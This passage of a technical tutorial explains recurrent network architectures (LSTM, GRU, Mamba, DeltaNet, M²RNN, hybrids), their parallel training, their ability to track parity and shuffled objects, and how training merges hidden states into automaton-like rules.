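| Bifurcation | Save the weights often, and search for fixed points and cycles just before and after a jump in the loss | One appears, disappears or changes stability |
| Chaos | Estimate the largest Lyapunov exponent, or run the network from two nearly identical states | The exponent is positive, or the states separate exponentially |

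In the worked example at the start of this section, changing w from 0.499 to 0.501 lowers the loss by 0.0015. Dividing the change in loss by the 0.002 change in w gives the expected slope of −0.75. If the loss jumps but the fixed points and cycles do not change, the state may have crossed a boundary between two existing attractors.

A vanishing gradient is the easiest of these signs to misread. A tiny δₜ at the start of the sequence can mean that the network has lost the early inputs, or that it stores them so securely that small changes make no difference. Replacing an early input with a quite different one and checking whether the output changes can distinguish the two cases. For the single neuron at w = 2, reversing the sign of the starting state moves the final state from 0.958 to −0.958, even though the derivative over 20 steps is only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶.

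## Choosing the update rule: gates, linear recurrences and parallel training

The 1994 trade-off between a secure memory and a trainable one applies when irrelevant inputs disturb the stored value and the update rule has to pull it back. A gate, which is a learned factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies a signal, can keep those inputs out. When a gate blocks new inputs, the network can hold a value without pulling it towards a fixed point, and the training signal passes back through that value almost undiminished.

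### The LSTM and the GRU

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, carries two vectors from one step to the next. The cell c stores values, and the rest of the network reads h. Together they make up the hidden state. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins added a forget gate in 1999, which gave the form now in general use:

fₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁)

iₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂)

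oₜ = σ(W₃xₜ + U₃hₜ₋₁ + b₃)

uₜ = tanh(W₄xₜ + U₄hₜ₋₁ + b₄)

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ uₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Here σ is the sigmoid, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the W, U and b terms are weights. The forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old cell to keep, the input gate iₜ sets how much of the proposed value uₜ to write, and the output gate oₜ sets how much of the cell to output.

Suppose one entry of the cell is 0 when the network reads something worth remembering. The input gate opens to 1 and the proposed value is 0.8, so the cell now holds 0.8. The input gate then shuts to 0 for 100 steps, and at the end the output gate opens to 1. What comes out depends on the forget gate:

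| Forget gate | Share left after 100 steps | Cell value | Output h | Share left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.293 | 0.285 | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0.724 | 0.619 | 37% |

The share left is also the derivative of the later cell value with respect to the earlier one, along the direct path through the cell. At 0.999, the training signal along this path therefore keeps 90% of its strength over 100 steps. Signals on other paths, which run through hₜ₋₁ inside the gates, can still vanish or explode. An untrained gate is near 0.5, which would leave about 8 × 10⁻³¹ of the signal after 100 steps, so designers commonly start b₁ at a positive number to keep the forget gate open early in training.

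The input gate has to be nearly as precise. If the forget gate is at 0.99, the proposed values are all close to 1, and the input gate stays at 0.01 instead of 0, irrelevant inputs add about 0.63 to the cell over 100 steps. That is more than twice what remains of the stored 0.8.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Cho and colleagues published in 2014, is a shorter variant with a single stored vector and two gates. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, write it in essentially this form:

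zₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁)

rₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂)

uₜ = tanh(W₃xₜ + U₃(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b₃)

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ

The gate zₜ replaces both the forget gate and the input gate, and rₜ sets how much of the old state goes into the proposed value. A GRU has three sets of weights where an LSTM has four, so it is a quarter smaller at the same width. However, it cannot count as an LSTM can. Its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a number between −1 and 1, so a state that starts at 0 never leaves that range. An LSTM with its forget and input gates both at 1 can add almost 1 to its cell at every step.

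### Why these networks were slow to train

Every gate in an LSTM or a GRU depends on hₜ₋₁, so step t cannot start until step t − 1 is complete. A modern graphics processor has about 10,000 cores (Gonzalez, 2026, *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation*), and a long chain of small steps leaves most of them idle. A transformer has no such chain during training, because the whole text is already available and it can process all positions at once.

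*M2RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes two further inefficiencies. The processor splits the multiplication of hₜ₋₁ by its weight matrix among many units, and each unit needs the others' results for the next step, so the units must write their results to slower main memory and read them back at every step. The fastest multiplication circuits also work on blocks of 16 rows. Some programs fill a block by running 16 sequences side by side, but large models often leave memory for only a few. With four sequences, 75% of the arithmetic is done on padding.

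### Linear recurrences and the associative scan

A linear recurrence avoids the chain by removing the non-linear function from the path between one hidden state and the next:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

Aₜ and Bₜ may depend on the current input but not on the hidden state. A network can still apply non-linear functions between layers, which makes the stack as a whole non-linear.

Write bₜ for Bₜxₜ. Each step is then a pair (Aₜ, bₜ), meaning "multiply by Aₜ and add bₜ". Two such steps in a row make another step of the same kind. As Gonzalez shows, doing (A₁, b₁) and then (A₂, b₂) is the same as doing

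(A₂A₁, b₂ + A₂b₁)

Take four steps with one hidden number that starts at 2:

| Step | Multiply by | Add | h, computed in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.75 |

One processor can merge steps 1 and 2 into (0.5, 6) while another merges steps 3 and 4 into (0.25, 1). Merging these results in the next round gives (0.125, 2.5) for all four steps, and 0.125 × 2 + 2.5 = 2.75, as before. In the same round, another processor can merge steps 1 and 2 with step 3, which gives (0.25, 3) and the missing h₃ = 3.5. This method, called the associative scan, works because merging is associative, meaning that the grouping does not affect the result. With enough processors, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, so a sequence of 1,024 items needs 10 rounds instead of 1,024 steps.

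Non-linear steps are associative too, because function composition always is, but Gonzalez explains that the merged step is hard to store. Two linear steps merge into one pair of the same size, whereas two tanh steps do not merge into one tanh step, and the description grows with every merge. Merging linear steps can also take a lot of computation, because each merge needs on the order of n³ multiplications if Aₜ is a full n × n matrix. Designers therefore choose matrices with a simple structure, often diagonal ones, in which each hidden number has its own factor and does not mix with the others.

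### Mamba and the delta rule

Mamba is a family of linear recurrences that descends from state space models, equations that control engineers use for systems changing continuously in time. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, give the update of the first two versions as

hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ, with αₜ = exp(ΔₜAₜ)

The network computes the positive number Δₜ from the current input. Aₜ is negative, so αₜ lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a forget gate. With Aₜ = −1 and Δₜ = 0.01, the network keeps 99% of the old state and gives the current input a weight of 0.01. With Δₜ = 2, it keeps 13.5% and gives the input a weight of 2. The update is "selective" because the input sets how much the network remembers.

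Unlike an LSTM's gates, αₜ cannot depend on what the memory already contains. An LSTM's input gate takes hₜ₋₁ as an input, so the LSTM can learn not to store a name if it has already stored one. A single Mamba layer cannot make that choice directly, though further layers can partly compensate.

DeltaNet stores pairs of keys and values in a matrix H, somewhat as a dictionary stores words and definitions. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, write its delta rule as

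Hₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Hₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. The network computes the key kₜ (a vector of length 1), the value vₜ and the strength βₜ from the current input. To look something up, it multiplies H by a query vector, and a query equal to kₜ returns the value stored under that key. The update removes a fraction βₜ of the old value under kₜ and adds the same fraction of the new one. If a key holds 5 and the network writes 3 to it, β = 1 leaves 3 and β = 0.5 leaves 4. A rule that only added would leave 8. Values under keys at right angles to kₜ do not change. Gated DeltaNet also multiplies the old state by a forget gate, so that it can clear everything at once.

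### What linearity can cost

A linear recurrence can solve parity with one hidden number that starts at 1:

hₜ = (1 − 2xₜ)hₜ₋₁

An input of 0 multiplies h by 1 and an input of 1 multiplies it by −1, so h is 1 when the number of 1s is even and −1 when it is odd. On the sequence 1011, h goes to −1, stays there, returns to 1 and ends at −1, because the sequence has three 1s. Every factor has magnitude 1, so the training signal does not fade.

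A linear recurrence whose factors are all between 0 and 1 cannot track parity, which is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In an unbroken run of 1s, the input never changes, so the rule is hₜ = a·hₜ₋₁ + b with a and b fixed. Each change in h is then a times the previous change, so all the changes have the same sign. This means h either settles or keeps moving in one direction, while the right answer alternates forever. A complicated output function could convert a growing count back into odd and even, but only up to some limit. Mishra and colleagues cite a general result by Grazzi and colleagues that state space models with only positive factors, as Mamba and Gated DeltaNet ordinarily have, cannot solve parity.

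Designers have repaired this in two ways. In DeltaNet, the factor in the direction of the key is 1 − β. Letting β range up to 2 instead of 1 extends the factor down to −1. Mamba-3 instead treats pairs of hidden numbers as points in a plane and rotates them by an angle that depends on the input, and half a turn for every 1 solves parity. Lahoti and colleagues trained networks on short sequences and tested them on longer ones. The arithmetic tasks use numbers that wrap round, like hours on a clock, and a score of about 0 corresponds to guessing:

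| Network | Parity | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 0.9 | 47.8 | 0.9 |
| Mamba-3 without rotation | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Mamba-3 | 100 | 98.5 | 87.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet with factors from −1 to 1 | 100 | 99.3 | 93.5 |

Rotation by a fixed schedule, which ignores the input, scored only 1.6 on parity. The dependence on the input is therefore what matters.

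### Tracking shuffled objects

Parity is an easy case of state tracking because the order of the inputs doesn't matter. Order does matter when the inputs shuffle a row of objects, since swapping the objects in places 1 and 2, then those in places 2 and 3, gives a different arrangement from making the same swaps in the reverse order.

Theorists measure the difficulty of such tasks by the circuits that can perform them. The class TC⁰ contains the tasks that circuits with a fixed number of layers can do at any input length, provided that the circuit's size grows only polynomially. Parity is in TC⁰, but tracking arbitrary shuffles of five objects is not, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Mishra and colleagues summarize proofs that two kinds of network can perform only tasks in TC⁰: transformers with a fixed number of layers that answer without writing out intermediate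 steps, and linear recurrences whose matrix Aₜ is diagonal or the same for every input. If the conjecture is true, no amount of training would let either kind track five objects at every length. Linear recurrences whose matrices depend on the input and mix the hidden numbers can exceed this limit.

DeltaNet's matrix is of that kind. With β = 2 and a key proportional to (1, −1, 0), it swaps the first two of three entries and leaves the third unchanged. One step can therefore swap any two entries, but cyclically shifting all three takes two swaps. Gated DeltaProduct, an extension of Gated DeltaNet, therefore multiplies several such matrices together at each step.

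Mishra and colleagues tested this on shuffles of three objects. They trained four networks on sequences of length 128 and tested them up to length 512:

| Network | Update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | Non-linear | At least 99.5% accuracy up to length 512 |
| M²RNN | Non-linear | At least 99.5% accuracy up to length 512 |
| Gated DeltaProduct, two matrices per step | Linear | Nearly perfect to about 256, then falling |
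| Gated DeltaNet with factors from −1 to 1 | Linear | Did not learn the task |

The TC⁰ limit applies only from five objects up, so it does not explain the failures. Gated DeltaProduct could represent the right rule at every length, but training found one that works only up to a certain length. A likely cause is the drift that the parity network showed at w = 0.9. Moving three objects along by one place is a rotation of 120°. If training arrives at 120.15° instead, the state is 19° off after 128 moves, which is still closest to the right answer, but after 400 it is 60° off and halfway to a wrong one. A linear update has nothing to correct this drift, whereas a tanh can create stable states that absorb small errors. Mishra and colleagues did not test this explanation.

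Gated DeltaNet's complete failure is harder to generalize from. Grazzi and colleagues had reported that it can learn shuffles of three and of five objects when its factors can go as low as −1, so the outcome probably depends on details such as the number of layers.

### Tracking variables in code

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), whereas most tests of state tracking supply the correct state after every input. Siems and colleagues turned the shuffling task into records of a Python session. Each line rearranges the values of five variables, and an occasional print command reveals part of the arrangement. To predict the printed value, a model must have tracked the rearrangements since the start.

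They trained models with 280 million parameters on 15,000 such records, with 8 to 64 commands each. DeltaNet with factors from −1 to 1 learned the task with all five seeds and continued to work on longer records with fewer print commands. A transformer and DeltaNet with factors from 0 to 1 both failed. Fine-tuning an existing transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, worked for simple swaps when print commands were frequent, but accuracy fell as these became rarer.

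The successful network also used the mechanism that the theory predicts. One of the parallel units ("heads") in its twelfth layer consistently set β close to 2. When Siems and colleagues scaled β down in that head, making negative factors impossible, tracking broke down. Doing the same to any other head in the layer made no difference. DeltaNet probably succeeded here, after failing the test with three objects, because a line of code contains several tokens, which gives the network several matrix steps for each rearrangement.

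Real programs are harder to track because their text does not always determine what happened. If a line swaps two variables only when a random number is below 0.5, the best a model can do is keep a probability for each possible arrangement. When a later print command rules out some arrangements, the model must set their probabilities to 0 and divide the remaining ones by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. That division is not linear in the stored numbers, so a linear recurrence has to carry the undivided numbers forward, and the output function has to do the division.

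Siems and colleagues give an example with three possible states, whose probabilities are 0, ½ and ½. A random event moves half of the probability from the second and third states to the first, and the next input reveals that the state is not the first. The correct probabilities are again 0, ½ and ½, but without dividing by their sum, the numbers are 0, ¼ and ¼. Each repetition halves them, and after about 150 repetitions they are too small for a 32-bit floating-point number and become 0.

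In this example, a factor of 2 at each reveal would repair the damage. In general, though, the right factor depends on the current probabilities, so Aₜ, which depends only on the input, cannot supply it. Revealing the complete state also removes the problem, since the network can then overwrite everything. Siems and colleagues present these sequences as strong evidence of a barrier rather than a proof that no linear recurrence could handle them, and their experiments do not show a non-linear network succeeding where a linear one fails. How often real code produces such sequences is also unknown.

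### Training non-linear recurrences in parallel

Newton's method offers a way to run a non-linear recurrence in parallel. It treats the hidden states at all steps as unknowns, starts from a guess for every one of them, and improves all the guesses together. If g is the current guess for hₜ₋₁, it replaces the update rule f near g by a straight line:

new hₜ = f(g) + f′(g) × (new hₜ₋₁ − g)

This is a linear recurrence in the new values, so an associative scan can solve it. The program then computes new linear approximations at the improved guesses and repeats.

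Take the rule hₜ = 1 − ½hₜ₋₁², starting from h₀ = 0, with a first guess of 0 everywhere:

| Round | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.617 |

The last row is exact, apart from rounding. Each round makes at least one more state exact, so a sequence of length T needs at most T rounds. Using all T rounds would be slower than running the network normally, so the method saves time only if all the states become accurate in far fewer rounds. Here, h₄ is nearly accurate by round 3.

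Gonzalez proves that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length if the network's largest Lyapunov exponent is negative, meaning that small disturbances die out, and that convergence is too slow for the method to be useful if the exponent is positive. Parallel hardware can therefore run a network quickly if its state is easy to predict from an approximate starting point. The backward pass takes only one scan, because the recursion for δₜ is linear even in a non-linear network.

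Danieli and colleagues, at Apple, used the method to train GRUs and LSTMs with up to 7 billion parameters as language models. Three rounds were enough in every case, although they warn that anyone using a new update rule must check this again. Their program ran up to 665 times faster than a plain step-by-step version. The table gives perplexity for the 7-billion-parameter models. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, as the number of equally likely choices that would leave it equally uncertain, so lower is better:

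| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 8.62 |
| Parallel LSTM | 9.16 |
| Parallel GRU | 9.19 |
| Transformer | 9.55 |

To reach this speed, Danieli and colleagues made the recurrent weight matrices diagonal. The scan multiplies matrices of step derivatives, which for 1,000 hidden units would otherwise have a million entries each. Diagonal weights cut this to 1,000 for the GRU. Each hidden unit then uses only its own past state, and the layers above mix information between units. Mishra and colleagues object that this gives up much of what a non-linear recurrence can compute. They add that running the steps in order may take less computation, since nobody knows the number of rounds in advance.

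In single-layer tests, the parallel GRU and LSTM both scored 100% on parity, against 51% for Mamba-2 and 53% for a transformer. But parity needs only one hidden number, as the hand-built network showed, so this test could not have revealed any harm from the missing connections. Tracking shuffled objects would be a better test.

### Larger states for non-linear networks

M²RNN keeps the full mixing of hidden units and accepts that the steps must run in order. Mishra and colleagues argue that GRUs and LSTMs did badly as language models mainly because their states were small. The state in M²RNN is a matrix, as in DeltaNet, and its update is

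Zₜ = tanh(Hₜ₋₁W + kₜvₜᵀ)

Hₜ = fₜHₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ)Zₜ

A key of 64 numbers and a value of 16 fill a matrix of 1,024 numbers, so the state grows much faster than the number of weights. The forget gate fₜ depends only on the input, so the program can compute it for all steps in advance. Each remaining step is a matrix multiplication whose shape graphics processors handle well, even with a single sequence.

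For models with 410 million parameters, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 33.7 for a simple recurrent network, 25.8 for a GRU, 22.9 for both M²RNN and Mamba-2, and 22.7 for Gated DeltaNet. M²RNN nearly matched Gated DeltaNet while keeping its tanh and using a state only a third as large. This supports the argument about size, since a non-linear update evidently does not by itself prevent good language modelling.

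### Hybrids of recurrent and attention layers

A recurrent layer compresses all earlier input into a state of fixed size, so it loses exact details from long texts. An attention layer, the central part of a transformer, stores a record of every earlier item and can retrieve details from any of them, but the record grows with the text and the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Hybrid models use mostly recurrent layers with occasional attention layers. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, lists Nemotron-H, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear among recent examples.

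Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a comparison at a realistic scale, between a hybrid and the institute's own transformer Olmo 3. The other two rows come from smaller experiments:

| Hybrid | Recurrent layers per attention layer | Parameters | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo Hybrid, with Gated DeltaNet | 3 | 7 billion | Matched Olmo 3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after 49% fewer training tokens |
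| Mamba-3 hybrid | 5 | 1.5 billion | Scored 58.5 on extracting facts from web pages, against 48.9 for a transformer and 28.5 for Mamba-3 alone |
| M²RNN hybrid | 7 | 7 billion, with 1.1 billion active per token | Perplexity of 13.0, against 13.5 for a Gated DeltaNet hybrid and 14.9 for a transformer |

Olmo Hybrid also did better than Olmo 3 on long texts. On RULER, a test of long-text abilities, it scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3 when both models were extended to long inputs with the same method. A different extension method raised the hybrid's score to 85.0. At 4,000 tokens the hybrid scored slightly lower than Olmo 3. Before the later training stages, it was also slightly worse at coding and general question answering.

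The 49% figure may overstate what the architecture contributes. Ai2 trained Olmo Hybrid on the improved data mix it had developed for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, so some of the advantage over the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 may come from the data. On a sample of ordinary web text, the saving was 35%. Ai2's fitted curves predict that the saving will grow with model size, but Ai2 reports that the differences between the curves are not statistically conclusive.

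Adding attention can also make a recurrent model worse on texts longer than those in training. Lahoti and colleagues trained models on 2,048 tokens and asked them to find a number hidden in a passage of 4,096. In the easiest version, Mamba-3 alone scored 88.2, the hybrid scored 36.2, and the transformer scored 0. Rescaling the output of each Mamba-3 layer raised the hybrid's score to 100, but its score for extracting facts from another set of documents fell from 65.9 to 52.4. They conclude that nobody yet knows the best arrangement for a hybrid.

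A hybrid can combine different kinds of recurrence. Mishra and colleagues replaced one recurrent layer in the 7-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet hybrid with an M²RNN layer. Perplexity fell from 13.51 to 13.07, close to the 13.00 of the hybrid that used M²RNN in all its recurrent layers. Training speed stayed within 6% of the original.

### What speaks for each choice

The best update rule depends on the task and on how much training it needs:

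| Update rule | Reasons to choose it | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM or GRU | Exact tracking with a small network; gates can respond to what the memory holds | Slow to train on long sequences; small state |
| Mamba-2 | Fast training and good perplexity for its cost | Cannot keep an exact parity |
| Mamba-3, or DeltaNet with factors down to −1 | Fast training with some exact tracking | Small errors in the factors can build up over long sequences |
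| GRU or LSTM with diagonal weights, trained by Newton's method | Non-linear updates at billions of parameters | Hidden units do not mix within a layer; the number of rounds needs checking |
| M²RNN | Exact tracking with a large state | Steps must run in order, so it suits a few layers best |
| Hybrid | Exact recall of earlier text, with less memory than a transformer | Behaviour beyond the training length depends on details that are hard to foresee |

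A GRU is the natural first choice for a small controller or a detector that must keep an exact state for a long time, since slow training matters little at that size. For a large language model, the evidence favours mostly linear layers with some attention, and perhaps one non-linear layer.

Linear recurrences are also easier to analyse. For a given sequence, the input at step s contributes exactly AₜAₜ₋₁…Aₛ₊₁Bₛxₛ to hₜ, so anyone with the weights can compute how much of each input remains. The contributions in an LSTM interact, so they can't be separated this way. But the matrices in the linear recurrence depend on the inputs, which in a deep network come from the non-linear layers below. The formula therefore describes sequences the network has already processed, and does not by itself predict its behaviour on others.

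## Checking whether training has produced a rule

A network can reduce its training loss to zero by learning a rule that holds at any length, or by fitting the training sequences in a way that fails on longer ones. To tell which has happened, researchers have to examine the hidden states or test the network on sequences it was not trained on. Van Rossem and Saxe did both for parity, and worked out conditions under which gradient descent finds the rule.

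### From a tree to a finite automaton

In one experiment, researchers trained a network of 100 ReLU units on all 2,046 strings of up to 10 symbols, starting from small random weights. After each pass through the data, they recorded the hidden state each string led to. They treated two states as the same if the distance between them was less than 1% of the states' standard deviation. Following these states from symbol to symbol gives a transition table like an automaton's.

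At first the small weights placed all the strings close together, so the automaton had few states and its outputs were random. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every string. Such a tree works as a lookup table, with an answer for each training string but none for a string of 11 symbols. When the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, and they kept merging until every symbol led from one existing state to another. The error on longer strings, which had barely changed until then, dropped at all lengths at once. The finished network was correct in tests on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

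Merging can make a network correct at every length. Suppose the network answers all the training strings correctly, and every string of length 10 ends in exactly the same hidden state as some shorter string. The two strings get the same answer, so they have the same parity. Because they share a hidden state, adding the same symbols to both also leads to the same states. Replacing the first 10 symbols of an 11-symbol string with the matching shorter string therefore changes neither the final state nor the parity. The new string has at most 10 symbols, so the network answers it correctly, and so it answers the original correctly too. Repeating the replacement extends this to strings of any length.

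The argument holds only if the states match exactly, but the experiment allowed a small distance between them. For example, in the simpler hand-built parity network with w = 0.9999, every string of up to 10 symbols leaves the hidden state within 0.001 of 0 or 1, so a tolerance of 1% would reduce the network to the correct two-state automaton. Yet the network fails on a 1 followed by 6,932 zeros. Random strings of 10,000 symbols would not reveal the fault either, because the error in the hidden state reaches only about 0.32, and the answer goes wrong at 0.5. So success at length 10,000, though good evidence of a rule, does not rule out slow drift.

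### Why states merge

Many states are unlikely to end up in the same place by chance in a space with 100 dimensions. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the merging to continuity, which means that nearby hidden states produce nearby outputs. If two strings should have the same output and the network gets only the first right, moving the second string's state towards the first's also moves its output towards the right answer. Gradient descent therefore often reduces the loss by bringing the two states together.

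Their model of this effect follows two nearby states, a distance d apart, that the network reaches after reading two strings. The training data contain N continuations of these strings. A continuation is a sequence of zero or more further symbols after which the loss scores the output. Let s be the typical steepness of the output between the two states, so that their outputs differ by about s × d. If the two strings have the same target after every continuation, training has to bring s × d to zero, either by shrinking d, which merges the states, or by shrinking s, which makes the output insensitive to the difference between them.

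Gradient descent shrinks both at once, and in the model one quantity stays constant while it does so:

d² − N·r·s²

Here r is the speed at which training moves the hidden states, divided by the speed at which it changes the output maps. If the quantity is negative, d reaches zero while s is still positive, and the states merge. If it is positive, s reaches zero first and the states stay apart. With r = 1, the formula gives:

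| Starting d | Starting s | N | d² − N·s² | Final d | Final s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.87 | Merge |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0 | Stay apart |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.39 | Merge |

Two states therefore merge if their targets agree after every continuation in the data and if, at the start of training,

d² < N·r·s²

More continuations help because the loss averages over them. Each continuation's output map receives only 1/N of the training signal, while the two states receive all of it. If the targets differ after even one continuation, the outputs must stay different, so the states can't merge. In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs that merged matched on every possible future output.

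States that remain different can still give the right answers on the training data, because s is zero for the continuations in that data. But the loss does not make the network ignore the difference between those states after longer continuations.

### The amount of data and the scale of the starting weights

Small starting weights shrink the distance between two states at every step. Let G be the average factor by which they do so, with G below 1. Let m be the length of the shorter of the two strings, and n the length of their shortest continuation. Van Rossem and Saxe estimate that d² starts out proportional to Gᵐ and s² to Gⁿ, which turns the condition for merging into

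C < N·Gⁿ⁻ᵐ

where C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. In the parity data n is 0, because the loss also scores each string without any further symbols. The right-hand side is then N/Gᵐ. For strings of five symbols, reducing G from 0.5 to 0.1 raises it from 32N to 100,000N. For strings of one symbol, the same change only raises it from 2N to 10N.

The experiments showed the thresholds that this condition predicts. Van Rossem and Saxe varied the size of the training set and the scale of the starting weights, and every run fitted its training data. They then tested the networks on 30 strings of length 100. Networks with too little training data or overly large starting weights kept their trees and scored about 50%. Accuracy jumped to 100% past a sharp boundary. Because C is unknown, the formula predicts that a boundary exists but not where it is, so anyone using a new architecture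 has to find it by experiment.

The condition also explains why some redundant states survive. Short strings have a small m, so their states may stay separate even when the states of longer strings merge. In the experiment, merging began only above a certain string length, and some pairs above that length also stayed apart, possibly because they never came close together during training. The final automaton therefore had far more than two states. The extra states didn't change its answers, and a standard algorithm for removing duplicates reduced it to the two-state table for parity. Two training runs can therefore learn automata that look different but give the same answers.

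The simple version of the model predicts that states with the same targets only move closer together, so it does not explain why the tree appears first. In an extended version, two such states can drift at different speeds, so one may pull away from the other before they merge. The state of a longer string should move faster, because a change in the weights affects it at more steps. As this predicts, the states of two strings with very different lengths were more likely to separate before merging. The average distance between hidden states never fell during training, so the merging was not just a general shrinking of those states.

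Van Rossem and Saxe found similar results with tanh units and on tasks generated from random automata with up to seven states. The model leaves out noise, regularization and any effect involving more than two states at a time, so it explains one way a rule can form rather than everything that happens in training.

### A rule underneath a shortcut

Training can also lead a network away from a correct rule. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) describes experiments with linear recurrences of the form hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ. Networks with both terms fitted sequences of length 32 but failed on longer ones. Networks without bₜ, with the same width and training data, learned the exact automaton and stayed correct up to length 512, even when tracking shuffles of five objects.

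The failing networks had often learned the rule too. Removing the additive part, bₜ, after training, with no retraining, restored exact generalization in 18 of 20 seeds across parity and three shuffling tasks, in networks just wide enough for the task. In another test, the networks started from an exact solution with bₜ set to zero, and training increased bₜ and destroyed their ability to handle longer sequences. The linear networks in the shuffling test by Mishra and colleagues may therefore have failed at long lengths because of the additive part rather than drift.

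*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) also reports that performance on long inputs need not improve steadily as the training loss falls. It may rise and fall, so the loss curve does not show when a network has learned to generalize well. In that work, all six networks trained on binary addition or multiplication succeeded on the longest inputs tested, after learning from at most 100 short demonstrations each. Networks can therefore generalize well from a few short examples, even on tasks harder than parity.

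### Runs that differ only in seed

Two networks can fit the same training data equally well and behave differently outside it. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) showed this first with 10,000 networks, each with two neurons and four weights. The networks had to move their state from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in 10 units of time, and the loss did not depend on what happened afterwards. Some networks came to rest near the target, some entered a cycle that passed near it, and some passed through it and then decayed to zero.

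They then trained 400 simple recurrent networks, with 20 to 50 hidden units, on each of three tasks. In one task, the network received two pulses between 20 and 50 steps apart and had to produce its own pulse after an equal delay. In some networks, the first pulse started a countdown from the longest training interval, and the second pulse moved the state to an earlier point on the same path. If the second pulse came too late, the countdown ran out and the network responded before the pulse arrived. Other networks used a separate path after the second pulse. In one of these networks, the state cycled while waiting for the second pulse, so a long delay did not trigger an early response.

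Turner and colleagues summarized each network as a graph of where its state goes with and without input. On this task, four graphs accounted for 93% of the 400 networks. A classifier given only activity from the training range predicted a network's graph better than chance, but it often confused two graphs that differed only in what the network did after responding. The mix of graphs also depended on the architecture, and the most common graph among GRUs did not appear in any of the 400 simple networks.

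Other studies have found similar differences. *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks* (Jarne and Laje, 2019) reports that small networks can solve the same timing and logic tasks with different dynamics. For *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms, changing only the seed. In every run the slowest rhythm had its own group of neurons, but how a network switched between a given pair of rhythms varied from run to run.

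### Evidence that networks share solutions

The largest body of evidence for shared solutions comes from Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes, four regularization strengths and 30 seeds for each combination. One task was the three-bit flip-flop, in which the network receives occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and must keep reporting the last pulse on each.

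A typical flip-flop network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of remembered values, arranged like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between them guided the state from one corner to another. Maheswaranathan and colleagues drew a graph of these connections for every network and found that the graphs were very similar across architectures. The positions of the hidden states varied much more and differed systematically between LSTMs, GRUs and simple networks.

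These results cover less than the word "universality" suggests. The graph comparison excluded networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common one. These were less than 10% of the total, but they may have included the networks with the most unusual solutions. A state also counted as a fixed point if it moved very slowly compared with the length of the task. By that standard, the parity networks at w = 1 and w = 0.9999 would look the same, even though only one is correct on every string. Finally, networks that share an arrangement of fixed points on the training task may still disagree on inputs outside it.

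Turner and colleagues, who did test such inputs, suggest that much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. The tasks in the universality study require a meaningful output at every step, which limits what the hidden state can do. Their own tasks require an answer only at the end, so a network has more freedom before then. When they tested a task from the universality study that requires a network to add up one of two noisy signals, the networks differed in degree but not in kind. This result supports their explanation, though they present it as a conjecture.

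Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for the factors that make seeds agree. They trained 3,400 simple networks on four tasks and tested them on sequences twice as long as those in training. Their results depend on whether one compares the movement of the hidden state, the weights, or the behaviour on longer sequences:

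| Change | Movement of the hidden state | Weights | Behaviour on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Regularization that favours sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

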